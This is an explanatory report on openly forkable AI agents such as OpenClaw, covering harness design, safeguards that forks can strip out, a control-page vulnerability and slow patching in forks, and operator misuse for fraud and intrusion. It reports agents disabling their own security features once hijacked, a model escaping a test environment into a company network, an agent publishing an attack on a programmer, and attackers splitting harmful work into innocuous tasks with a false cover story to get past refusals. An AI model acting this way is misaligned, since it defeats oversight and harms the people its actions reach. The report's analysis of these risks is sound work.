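# Openly forkable AI agents: misuse, reliability and liability

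## What an openly forkable AI agent is

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks with other software, like an email account, a web browser or a command line. An agent is openly forkable when its publisher releases the code under a licence that lets anyone copy it, change it and share the result. The most widely copied one of 2026 is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Because anyone may change such an agent, a single copy can contain the work of several strangers. When it does damage, it may be hard to say whose part failed and who should pay.

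Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used products and included only systems that met four conditions. A system had to work with little supervision and pursue a broad goal through several steps, which in practice meant at least three uses of a tool without help. It also had to be able to change something outside the conversation, such as a file, and cope with instructions that leave out details. An ordinary chatbot fails the third condition, so it usually does harm only when a person acts on its words, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

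### One task, part by part

In an everyday example from OpenClaw's version 2.0 announcement, your brother messages you to ask which iPad you bought for your father, and you tell the agent to find the answer and reply.

The language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in text and produces text. It has no mailbox, phone or record of last month. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists what the surrounding software, called the agent harness, has to supply: a loop that keeps the work going, memory that carries information from one model call to the next, and tools that act on the environment. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

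Your request reaches the harness first. In OpenClaw, a long-running process called the gateway holds the connections to the chat apps and attaches each incoming message to a session, the stored thread of earlier exchanges. The harness then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, its skills, its notes about you and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns a structured request to use a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for "iPad receipt". OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the harness checks that the request has the right form before running it. The harness adds the search results to the conversation and calls the model again. If the search found two receipts, the model might next output a request to open both, and then a request to send your brother a message. The harness sends the message, ends the loop and saves the transcript.

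The model never accesses the mailbox directly. Every action passes through the harness, so a publisher can add an approval step there, in which the program shows you the proposed action and waits for you to approve it. Anyone who can edit the code can remove this step.

Tools are the basic actions the harness can perform, such as reading and writing files, running commands, browsing and sending messages. A skill is an add-on that teaches the agent a task, usually a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes code. A skill for finding receipts might explain which mail folders to search and how shops word their subject lines. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined use the same file format for skills, which makes it easier to use a stranger's skill in different agents. Goldman (2026) points out in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that, unlike with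 ordinary apps, the user does not choose when to open a skill. The agent selects skills and chains them together during a task, so a small mistake in permissions can spread.

OpenClaw stores its memory as plain text files on the host's disk, one for lasting facts and others for daily notes. The harness loads some of them into the prompt when a session starts, so if the agent saved a note about the iPad at Christmas, the model may receive the answer without any search. However, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error or a planted instruction can also remain in stored state and affect later work, in other channels or for other users.

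The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open your accounts. The receipt task needs a mailbox and a messaging account, but an assistant meant to do anything needs far more. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists passwords, API secrets (the keys programs use to log in to services), browser history and cookies. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and has a reason to alarm people, but the list fits the tasks that OpenClaw's publishers advertise.

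All of it runs on a host computer, such as a laptop or a rented server. In the user's main session, OpenClaw's tools act directly on the host unless someone sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Without a sandbox, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can run arbitrary commands and read or write files. An agent asked for a receipt could therefore also wipe the disk.

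Barbaste and colleagues split a harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and extensions. The smallest harness in their study, Mini-SWE-Agent, covers all seven in about 100 lines of code, some of them barely. Its published scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because developers reported their own scores, using different models at different dates, but it suggests that a harness can lose most of its safety code and still complete tasks about as well.

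### Open harness, open weights

"Open-source AI" can refer to the harness or to the model. An open-source harness is code that anyone may read and change. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are available. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor use and close accounts. A harness, open or closed, can use either kind of model, which gives four common combinations.

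| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed harness** | ChatGPT Agent; Claude Code with Anthropic's models | A company's private assistant built on a downloaded model |
| **Open harness** | OpenClaw connected to Claude or GPT | NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's Nemotron models |

When the harness is closed and the model is hosted, one company often controls both. When the harness is open and the model is hosted, the operator can rewrite the harness but still depends on a provider that sees the requests. An operator who runs both on private hardware depends on no such provider. When a closed harness uses an open-weight model, the company that sells the harness has control.

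The distinctions in the table are less sharp in practice, for two reasons. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and refuse requests much as any provider can, so oversight depends on where the model runs as well as whether its weights are public. And OpenClaw selects its model through a configuration setting that lists the provider's name followed by the model's, so if a provider closes an account, the agent stops only until the operator picks another model.

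So far, most of the big agent products run on hosted models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. However, the index closed on 31 December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular, and its entry conditions favour products from large companies.

### What the licence allows

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a short licence that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It allows anyone to use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software, free of charge and for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text, which includes a disclaimer of liability. Lawyers call such a licence permissive. "Copyleft" licences such as the GNU General Public License, by contrast, require people who distribute a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms. Under the MIT licence, a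 company may keep its changes secret and remove safety features, and it need not tell the original authors that it has copied their work.

A fork is an independent copy of a project's code that its new holder can change and publish. Programmers call the original project "upstream" and everyone who copies, changes, sells or runs its code "downstream". A fork may take in each new upstream release or develop separately. Some assistants related to OpenClaw are not forks. ZeroClaw, a popular one, is written in a different programming language, so its developers could borrow OpenClaw's design but would have had to write their own code.

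Companies have used their freedom to sell products based on OpenClaw. Microsoft built a workplace product, Scout, on OpenClaw's code and contributes changes back. The software company Kilo sells a hosted version, as its *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* explains. In February 2026 the founder of AI.com advertised what he called the first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a user name.

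### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

The first open agent to reach a mass audience was Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards published in March 2023. The user typed in a goal, OpenAI's GPT-4 model produced a list of steps, and the program carried them out and fed the results back to the model. It often got stuck repeating itself. ReAct, a research method published in 2022, had already used the same basic cycle, alternating written reasoning with actions. Over the next two years companies built agents into their own products, and 24 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

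OpenClaw began as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published on 24 November 2025. Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's recorded history. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December and CLAWDBOT on 4 January 2026, soon respelled Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and then OpenClaw on 30 January. Accounts that mention only two renamings start from Clawdbot. Early copies may still carry one of the old names.

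The project grew quickly. By 2 March 2026 it had 47,700 forks and 247,000 stars, which users give to bookmark a project or show approval, on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in mid-February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). That foundation, an American non-profit, now publishes the code and has committed to keeping the MIT licence. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. On 15 November the project had 394,500 stars and 87,800 forks, according to the tracking site Trendshift (2026). Forks had grown by more than 80% since March and stars by about 60%, and the project was still gaining about 45 forks a day.

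None of these figures measures how many agents are running. On GitHub, a programmer who wants to propose a correction normally makes a fork first, and may never run it. One copy of OpenClaw under another user's account held 80,789 recorded changes in August and had no stars. The fork count also misses many installations, because the standard ways to install OpenClaw, an installer script or a downloadable package, don't create a fork. A company can also copy the code to its own servers and serve thousands of customers from there without appearing in the count. The foundation gives a far larger figure of 4.5 million "new claws" a week, but it doesn't define a claw, which could be an installation, an agent or something shorter-lived, so the figure can't show how many people use the program.

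Much of the evidence on open agents comes from OpenClaw, which is not typical in every way. Barbaste and colleagues mostly studied coding tools and included OpenClaw as a contrast because it is built around messaging. Findings about its chat channels may not hold for an agent that only edits code.

### The people in the chain

Six parties matter when an agent causes harm. The publisher releases the original code. A fork maintainer maintains a modified copy, as a hobby or as a product. A skill author writes an add-on, perhaps under a pseudonym. The model provider supplies the language model. The operator runs a particular copy, gives it access to accounts and sets its goals. The injured person bears the loss, and may be the operator or someone who has never heard of the agent.

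One party can hold several of these positions. OpenAI provides models that OpenClaw can use, employs Steinberger and donates to the foundation. Two parties can also share the operator's position. When Kilo runs OpenClaw for a customer, Kilo controls the computer and the customer supplies the goals. The named publisher may not have developed every part of the agent, either. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its core is the work of another open project, Pi.

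Three kinds of risk arise along this chain. Misuse risk is the chance that someone deliberately causes harm with an agent, either their own or a hijacked one. Reliability risk is the chance that an agent causes harm nobody intended. Liability risk is the chance that the law makes the wrong party pay for the harm or leaves the injured person uncompensated.

### An invented case

Suppose a group of volunteers publishes an agent under the MIT licence. Their version waits for the user's approval before every deletion, payment and public post. (OpenClaw, by contrast, runs commands on its host without approval by default.) A small company forks the code, removes the approval step because it makes the product slow to use, connects the agent to a hosted model, and sells it as an assistant.

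A customer installs the assistant on her home computer and gives it access to her files, her bank and her social media account. She adds a skill for household paperwork that a stranger has posted online. When she asks the assistant to clear up her files and pay her bills, it deletes her family photographs, sends 8,000 euros to the wrong account and publishes a false accusation about another person.

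The customer is both the operator and the person harmed with respect to the photographs and the money. The third person bought nothing and accepted no terms of use. The cause is unknown. The skill may have contained a hostile or careless instruction, or the model may have produced a bad request without any influence from the skill. In each case, the volunteers' approval step would have given the customer a chance to refuse.

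## What copying and modification do to safeguards and updates

After the company in the invented case deleted the approval step, the hosted model could still refuse a request, its provider could close the account, and the bank could hold a payment. A fork maintainer can remove anything in the agent's code but does not control safeguards that run on other people's computers.

### Safeguards layer by layer

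*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes three layers of protection in OpenClaw: the model may refuse to produce a dangerous command, permission rules can block a tool, and some high-risk operations require a person's approval. The table also includes the safeguards around the agent. Its last column assumes the operator runs the open-weight model on private hardware rather than through a hosting company.

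| Safeguard | Who controls it | Can a fork drop it? | Does it survive a switch from a hosted to an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | The model provider, through training | Not directly, but a fork can use a different model | Depends on the new model, which anyone holding the weights can retrain |
| Provider monitoring and account closure | The model provider | No, as long as the fork uses that provider | No |
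| Approval steps and tool permissions | The publisher writes them; fork maintainers and operators can change them | Yes | Yes, if they are still in the code |
| Sandbox | The publisher usually supplies it; the operator turns it on | Yes, unless someone enforces it from outside the agent | Yes |
| Logs on the host | The publisher writes the logging code; the operator keeps the files | Yes | Yes, but the provider no longer has its own record of requests |
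| Controls at websites and banks | The website or bank | No | Yes |

Refusals come from the model's training, but the harness also affects how far an attack gets. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases against OpenClaw and five Chinese products derived from it. In OpenClaw itself, no attempt to smuggle data out succeeded when the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, but 20% succeeded when it was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two models are too few to show that open-weight models refuse less in general.

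Wang and colleagues also compared OpenClaw with KimiClaw, Moonshot's own OpenClaw product, using Kimi K2.5 in both. Attempts to spread from one computer to others succeeded in 8% of cases in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw. Since the model was the same, they think the harness probably explains the difference. The percentages are imprecise, because 205 cases in 13 categories average only about 16 per category. Still, the gap is large, and it appeared even though KimiClaw had gained a safeguard that OpenClaw lacks, a filter on Kimi's website that blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms.

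Provider monitoring doesn't depend on the fork's code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that agents like OpenClaw need a key for the model and credentials for the user's other accounts. Whoever issued a key can cancel it, however much the fork has changed. But the operator can then switch to another provider or run a model at home that needs no key.

An agent can lose its approval steps and sandbox without anyone deciding to remove them. An agent like OpenClaw can modify its own code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such an agent usually runs with the user's privileges, so if hijacked it could in theory turn off its security features. An installation might then differ from the original even if nobody has published a fork. An employer can guard against this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine,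 a simulated computer whose limits the agent has no permission to change.

OpenClaw keeps its logs and conversation records on the operator's own disk. If a fork removes logging and also runs its own model, there may be no record of what the model received and returned. A bank would still have a record of any payment the agent made.

Controls at websites and banks still work when an agent is copied or modified. But they cover only what happens on the website's or bank's own systems, so they could not have saved the customer's photographs.

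### CVE-2026-25253

A copy can also become less safe even if nobody changes it. If researchers find a flaw in the shared code and the publisher fixes only the original, the copy still has the flaw.

The web page for managing an OpenClaw agent had a flaw, recorded as CVE-2026-25253 in the CVE list, a public register of software vulnerabilities. If a user clicked a crafted link, an attacker could take control of the agent and use it to run commands on the computer. The attacker could also change the sandbox settings and tool permissions, according to GitHub's security advisory, *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026). One mistake in the harness therefore put several safeguards at risk at once.

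The upstream repair took three days. The security company Ethiack reported the flaw to OpenClaw's maintainers on 26 January 2026 and proposed a fix the next day, according to *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026). The maintainers added a fix to the main code on 28 January and released it in version 2026.1.29 on 29 January. Since then, users have had to confirm any new address before the page connects to it.

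Disclosure followed within days. Ethiack's post is dated 29 January. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared on 1 February and the advisory on 2 February. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, the date of a news report, but the official record appeared two days earlier.

By then the code had spread widely. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (3 February 2026) gives about 13,600 forks and more than 350,000 downloads from npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript packages. Every version before 2026.1.29 had the flaw, and copies could be at risk even if they were not reachable from the internet.

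The best measurement of unpatched copies comes from a February scan by the security company SecurityScorecard. Its post *Beyond the Hype* reports about 42,900 internet addresses with an exposed OpenClaw control page, and flags 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable to attacks that run code. A less direct measure in the same post gives a much higher figure. The control page's title changed when the project was renamed, and 78% of 23,505 pages still had "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the title. SecurityScorecard took this as a sign that most of them predated the fix.

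A title does not reliably identify the version, since a fork could adopt the fix and keep the old name. The two figures suggest that between a third and three quarters of the exposed copies lacked the fix shortly after its release. The share may have been higher or lower among copies the scan could not detect.

### Where fixes stall on the way to forks

When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, its users only have to install the new version, but users of a fork have to wait for the fork's maintainer to hear about the flaw, check whether the fork contains it, adapt the fix and release an update.

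A fork's maintainer may never hear of a vulnerability found in the original project. The machine-readable part of the advisory for CVE-2026-25253 names a single npm package, "clawdbot", so a scanning tool that looks up packages by name would not flag a fork with a different name. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, describe the general problem that vulnerability databases track only major, well-known forks.

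One study traced known flaws from 7,162 open-source projects into their forks, using Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. It found 2.2 million forks with a presumably vulnerable version somewhere in their history. In 1.7 million of these, the newest version of at least one branch still lacked the recorded fix. These totals overstate the danger, because most forks are personal copies with no other users. Only 1,364 of the unpatched forks had more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own.

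The team then narrowed the search to serious flaws in popular, active forks and checked 195 cases by hand. The fix was missing in 135 of them, and the fork had an equivalent repair in the other 60. Maintainers replied about 13 cases and confirmed 9. The maintainers of Sony's community version of Linux for its Xperia devices fixed theirs within days. Most of the others who replied accepted that their fork was vulnerable but lacked the resources to fix it.

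Even a well-maintained fork can be slow to adopt security fixes from the original project. Neovim is a popular text editor that split off from an older one, Vim. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) found that Neovim had adopted over 76% of Vim's security patches, with a median delay of 37 days. More than a quarter of the adopted patches took over three months.

Forks that handle money are often slow to adopt patches too, though not always. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) looked at five cryptocurrencies derived from Bitcoin's code, some worth billions, and found that only Litecoin consistently adopted Bitcoin's patches within a year. *BlockScope* (2022) examined six Bitcoin forks and found that four had released less than 20% of the patches within 200 days. Forks of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, released more than 80% in that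 time.

None of these studies covers AI agents, and OpenClaw's forks have far more to keep up with. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April. A batch of 150 arrived in late February, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first 73. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) put the total at 602 by 15 May. That is an average of nearly six a day, so a fork that took 37 days to repair each flaw would have about 210 unrepaired at any time. A fork that has changed little can avoid this backlog by merging each upstream release whole, but every merge takes substantial work for a fork that has rewritten large parts of the harness.

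Forks also have less time than before to apply a patch before the flaw becomes public. *X.js* (2026) studied vulnerabilities in software for Node.js, the platform OpenClaw runs on. It found that the median advisory in 2021 appeared 64 days after the patch, while recent ones typically appear within days. Earlier publication alerts both fork maintainers and attackers sooner. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times* recommends warning forks privately before publishing anything. That is feasible for a handful of cryptocurrencies, but a warning sent to 13,600 forks would be unlikely to stay secret.

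A fix can also stall at installation. The University of Toronto told its staff to turn off automatic downloads from npm and review every package before applying it. This is reasonable protection against tampered updates, but it also delays genuine ones.

Downstream products can introduce flaws that an upstream update won't fix. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, August 2026) reported a flaw in the network configuration of NemoClaw, which packages OpenClaw with NVIDIA's models. A malicious website could use the flaw to plant lasting instructions in the agent. Because the flaw is in NVIDIA's configuration, updating OpenClaw alone would not fix it.

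Skills age in a similar way, even when their authors mean well. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public collection, and found 1,555 that relied on outside software with a known vulnerability. In 78% of these, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, 88.7% of the warnings still applied, and authors had upgraded or removed the faulty component in only 1.7% of cases. Yet 55% of the affected skills had received some update, so not all of them had been abandoned.

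Li and colleagues found that an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3% of the affected skills, so these numbers overstate the practical danger. The lack of repair matters more for mistakes in a skill's own code. Of the 22 such mistakes the researchers reproduced in a test environment, 21 were exploitable.

### What a private fork costs

The often-cited $258,000 cost of maintaining a private fork, a modified copy that a company keeps for its own use, comes from a 2025 survey. Boysel and Lawson report the survey in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, a study by the Linux Foundation's research group. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Reports that Open Source Delivers Better ROI* puts the sample at over 500 IT leaders.

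The sum covers all of an organisation's private forks. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts it at 5,160 hours of work, or $258,000, per release cycle, the period between one version and the next. It reports that an average organisation maintains 86 private forks and that each takes about 60 hours. At the implied wage of $50 an hour, one fork costs about $3,000 per cycle.

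The average also covers organisations with very different workloads. Those with fewer than 250 employees spend 147 hours per cycle on all their forks, and those with more than 5,000 spend 11,152. The Linux Foundation encourages companies to contribute their changes upstream, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. However, the survey covered open-source components in general, and a fork of an agent with six advisories a day could easily need more than 60 hours. Even so, a company that sells the fork could afford $3,000, while a hobbyist would have to do a week and a half of full-time work for every release.

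### Why a publisher cannot recall code

When a company that runs a hosted product finds a dangerous fault, it can change the product for everyone at once or switch it off. The publisher of an open agent can delete its repository, withdraw its packages and publish a warning, but none of this removes copies from other people's computers. The publisher usually has no list of who holds copies, and the MIT licence has no clause that lets the publisher withdraw permission for code already released.

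Deleting the public copies would be hard. Lefeuvre and colleagues found vulnerable forks on 312 hosting sites, although 97% of the forks were on GitHub. Software Heritage also stores code from more than 400 million projects, so a deleted version may remain available there. A publisher can send an update to installations that still check for its releases, but a fork maintainer can point those installations to a different source, and an operator can turn updates off.

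Defenders of open source reply that the same freedom lets anyone repair a fork after its publisher stops maintaining it. Users of a closed product generally depend on the company for fixes, and when it ends support they are left with whatever flaws remain. Some evidence supports this reply. Ethiack, an outside company, wrote a proposed fix for CVE-2026-25253 within a day of reporting the flaw.

But somebody has to do the work, and most of the fork maintainers who responded to Lefeuvre and colleagues could not spare the time. A repaired fork also helps only the people who learn of it and switch. The argument is strongest for a widely used agent, where a company or a group of volunteers has a reason to take over, and weak for a fork with a few hundred users and one overworked maintainer.

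It is weaker still when someone has removed a safeguard on purpose. In the hypothetical case, the volunteers can't restore the approval step in the company's product. The customer could switch to the volunteers' version, which still has the step, but she would need to know that the step had existed.

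## Deliberate misuse by the people who run agents

The company in the invented case removed the approval step because it slowed the product down. An operator who wants to do harm has a stronger reason to remove it. Criminal law still applies to a fraudster who runs a fork, but the MIT licence permits use for any purpose, so the publisher has no contract term to enforce.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

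A fraudster who uses a chatbot has to do much of the work by hand. He pastes a victim's message into the chat, copies out the draft reply, and keeps track of what he has told each person. An agent like OpenClaw can do this for him. Its gateway keeps running while he sleeps, its memory files can hold notes on every victim, and its tools can send the messages.

He can also run many copies at once. The code is free, so he pays only for each extra copy's computing time and use of the model, which can be cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far.

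Closed agents can also use tools and run several tasks in parallel, but a company that runs both the harness and the model can watch the whole task. With an open harness, an operator can divide the work among several providers so that each sees only a fragment, or avoid providers altogether by running an open-weight model on private hardware.

In an early attempt at misuse, weeks after Auto-GPT's release in 2023, an anonymous user gave a modified copy, ChaosGPT, a list of goals that included destroying humanity and set it to run without asking for approval. That April, it searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter. It got no further; the harness let it keep running and use tools, but the language models of the time could not turn such a goal into a workable plan.

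### What 177,000 tools can do

An agent can act only through its tools, so the publicly available tools show roughly which abilities an operator could give an agent without building new ones. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. Developers bundle MCP tools into small programs called servers. An MCP server for email, for example, might contain one tool that searches messages and another that sends them.

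Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. He removed duplicates, entries that a language model classified as not real servers, and servers without clearly described tools, which left 19,388. The same model then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

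Action tools made up 36% of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Downloads are an imperfect guide to use, because a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool, and the calculation counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. Stein also had download figures for just 3,854 servers.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched the tools to occupations and used an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools matched occupations with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance was the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein saw a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse. In other high-stakes occupations,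 the tools usually handled the less serious tasks. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

The counts don't measure how many operators intend harm. They probably understate how many agents can move money, because an agent with a general-purpose tool such as a web browser can open a bank's website much as a person can. General-purpose tools, which a regulator watching only payment tools would miss, accounted for half of all downloads by the end of the period.

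### Fraud and harassment

Criminals already use AI for parts of a fraud. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) mentions cloning websites, carrying out some steps of an attack, and improving phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Sanabria, who writes for security professionals, expects attackers to avoid extra work unless they have to do it, but to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job.

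A chatbot is enough to improve a phishing message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to an agent, a program that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a tailored email and sent it. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link. The share was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 101 volunteers in four groups.

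An agent could in principle go further, talking with hundreds of victims for weeks and then collecting the money. *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), lists large-scale scams among the possible misuses of agents. This is plausible, since software can already do each step separately, but neither the phishing experiment nor Sanabria's examples involved an open agent that ran a fraud from start to finish.

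Harassment takes even less technical skill. A Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in 2025 had set up chatbots that impersonated a university professor and invited strangers to her home. He used commercial chatbot services, not an agent of his own. An agent could do more of a harasser's work, such as opening a new account whenever a website closed the last one, but this is speculation.

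In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected code the agent had submitted. Its anonymous operator later denied ordering the article, so this may not have been deliberate misuse.

### Computer intrusion

The evidence of real harm is stronger for computer intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and broken into a few. According to Anthropic, the AI did most of the work and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the American government, so it has a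 commercial interest in the threat.

Booz Allen also lists a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A model escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's network, so the intrusion isn't an example of an operator misusing an agent.

The attackers in the 2025 campaign used a hosted model and Claude Code, a closed harness, though they also built their own software around it. The campaign shows what a determined operator can do with an agent, but it doesn't show that the operator needs an open one.

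Laboratory tests show that open-weight models can now do some of the same work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Forks of agent software could be more exposed to this method, because their users may wait weeks for a fix that is already public.

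An attack that works in a laboratory still takes more work to use in a crime. In the Firefox experiment, a victim would have had to visit a malicious website. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued earlier in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in late October, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument, but says he is nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle the question, because many come from defenders who have found a flaw and want it repaired, and they don't show which models, if any, attackers were using.

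### Harm spread over innocuous steps

Providers train hosted models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters to block such requests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these safeguards work best against a single harmful request, such as asking a chatbot how to make an illegal weapon. They work far less well when the harm comes from a long sequence of actions, or from several tools or agents together, because each action may look harmless on its own.

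Suppose a fraudster wants a company to pay a false invoice. He asks his agent to look up the company's suppliers, write a polite payment reminder, fill in the bank details and send the email. Office assistants do these things every day. This is fraud because the bank account isn't the supplier's, and he can request every step without telling the agent that.

Gardhouse and colleagues give a different example, in which an outsider hijacks an agent that advises people on money or health. Each piece of advice seems helpful, but over time the agent steers the user by stressing some facts and playing down others. An operator who means harm from the start could steer users in the same way. In the 2025 espionage campaign, according to Anthropic, the attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was helping a security company test defences.

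This is an argument against judging each request separately, but a provider can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's whole history. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and closed the accounts, though some intrusions had already succeeded. An agent can make such patterns easier to spot, since its harness normally sends the conversation so far with every call to the model. However, whoever controls an open harness decides how much of that history to send.

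Gardhouse and colleagues see somewhat more promise in limiting who can use the most capable models and widening access in stages. They add that these measures give no control over how an agent uses the model once someone has access. The measures also stop working once the weights are public.

### The model underneath

ChaosGPT and the espionage campaign both had a loop, tools and a hostile operator, but the campaign had a far more capable model. Booz Allen reasonably argues that the risk depends on the whole system, including the harness, the tools and the degree of autonomy. But anyone can copy a good open harness for free, so the model is more likely to limit what a wrongdoer can do.

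The model also has to comply with harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say its successor, GLM-5.3, lacks meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can often train a model to stop refusing without losing its abilities, unless the developer removed dangerous knowledge before release.

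### How far open-weight models lag

An operator who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring has to accept a weaker model, though how much weaker depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which measures general AI ability. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

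On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that the estimate uses an index based on cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

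Timing explains part of the difference. Epoch AI made its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, and GLM-5.3 had been out since August. On the same scores, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when it was released. But Kimi was two months behind on the general index at its release, so timing doesn't explain all of it.

Open-weight models also seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Their average lag on Epoch AI's general index was four months in early 2026. In July, AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found Kimi roughly level with a closed model released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights.

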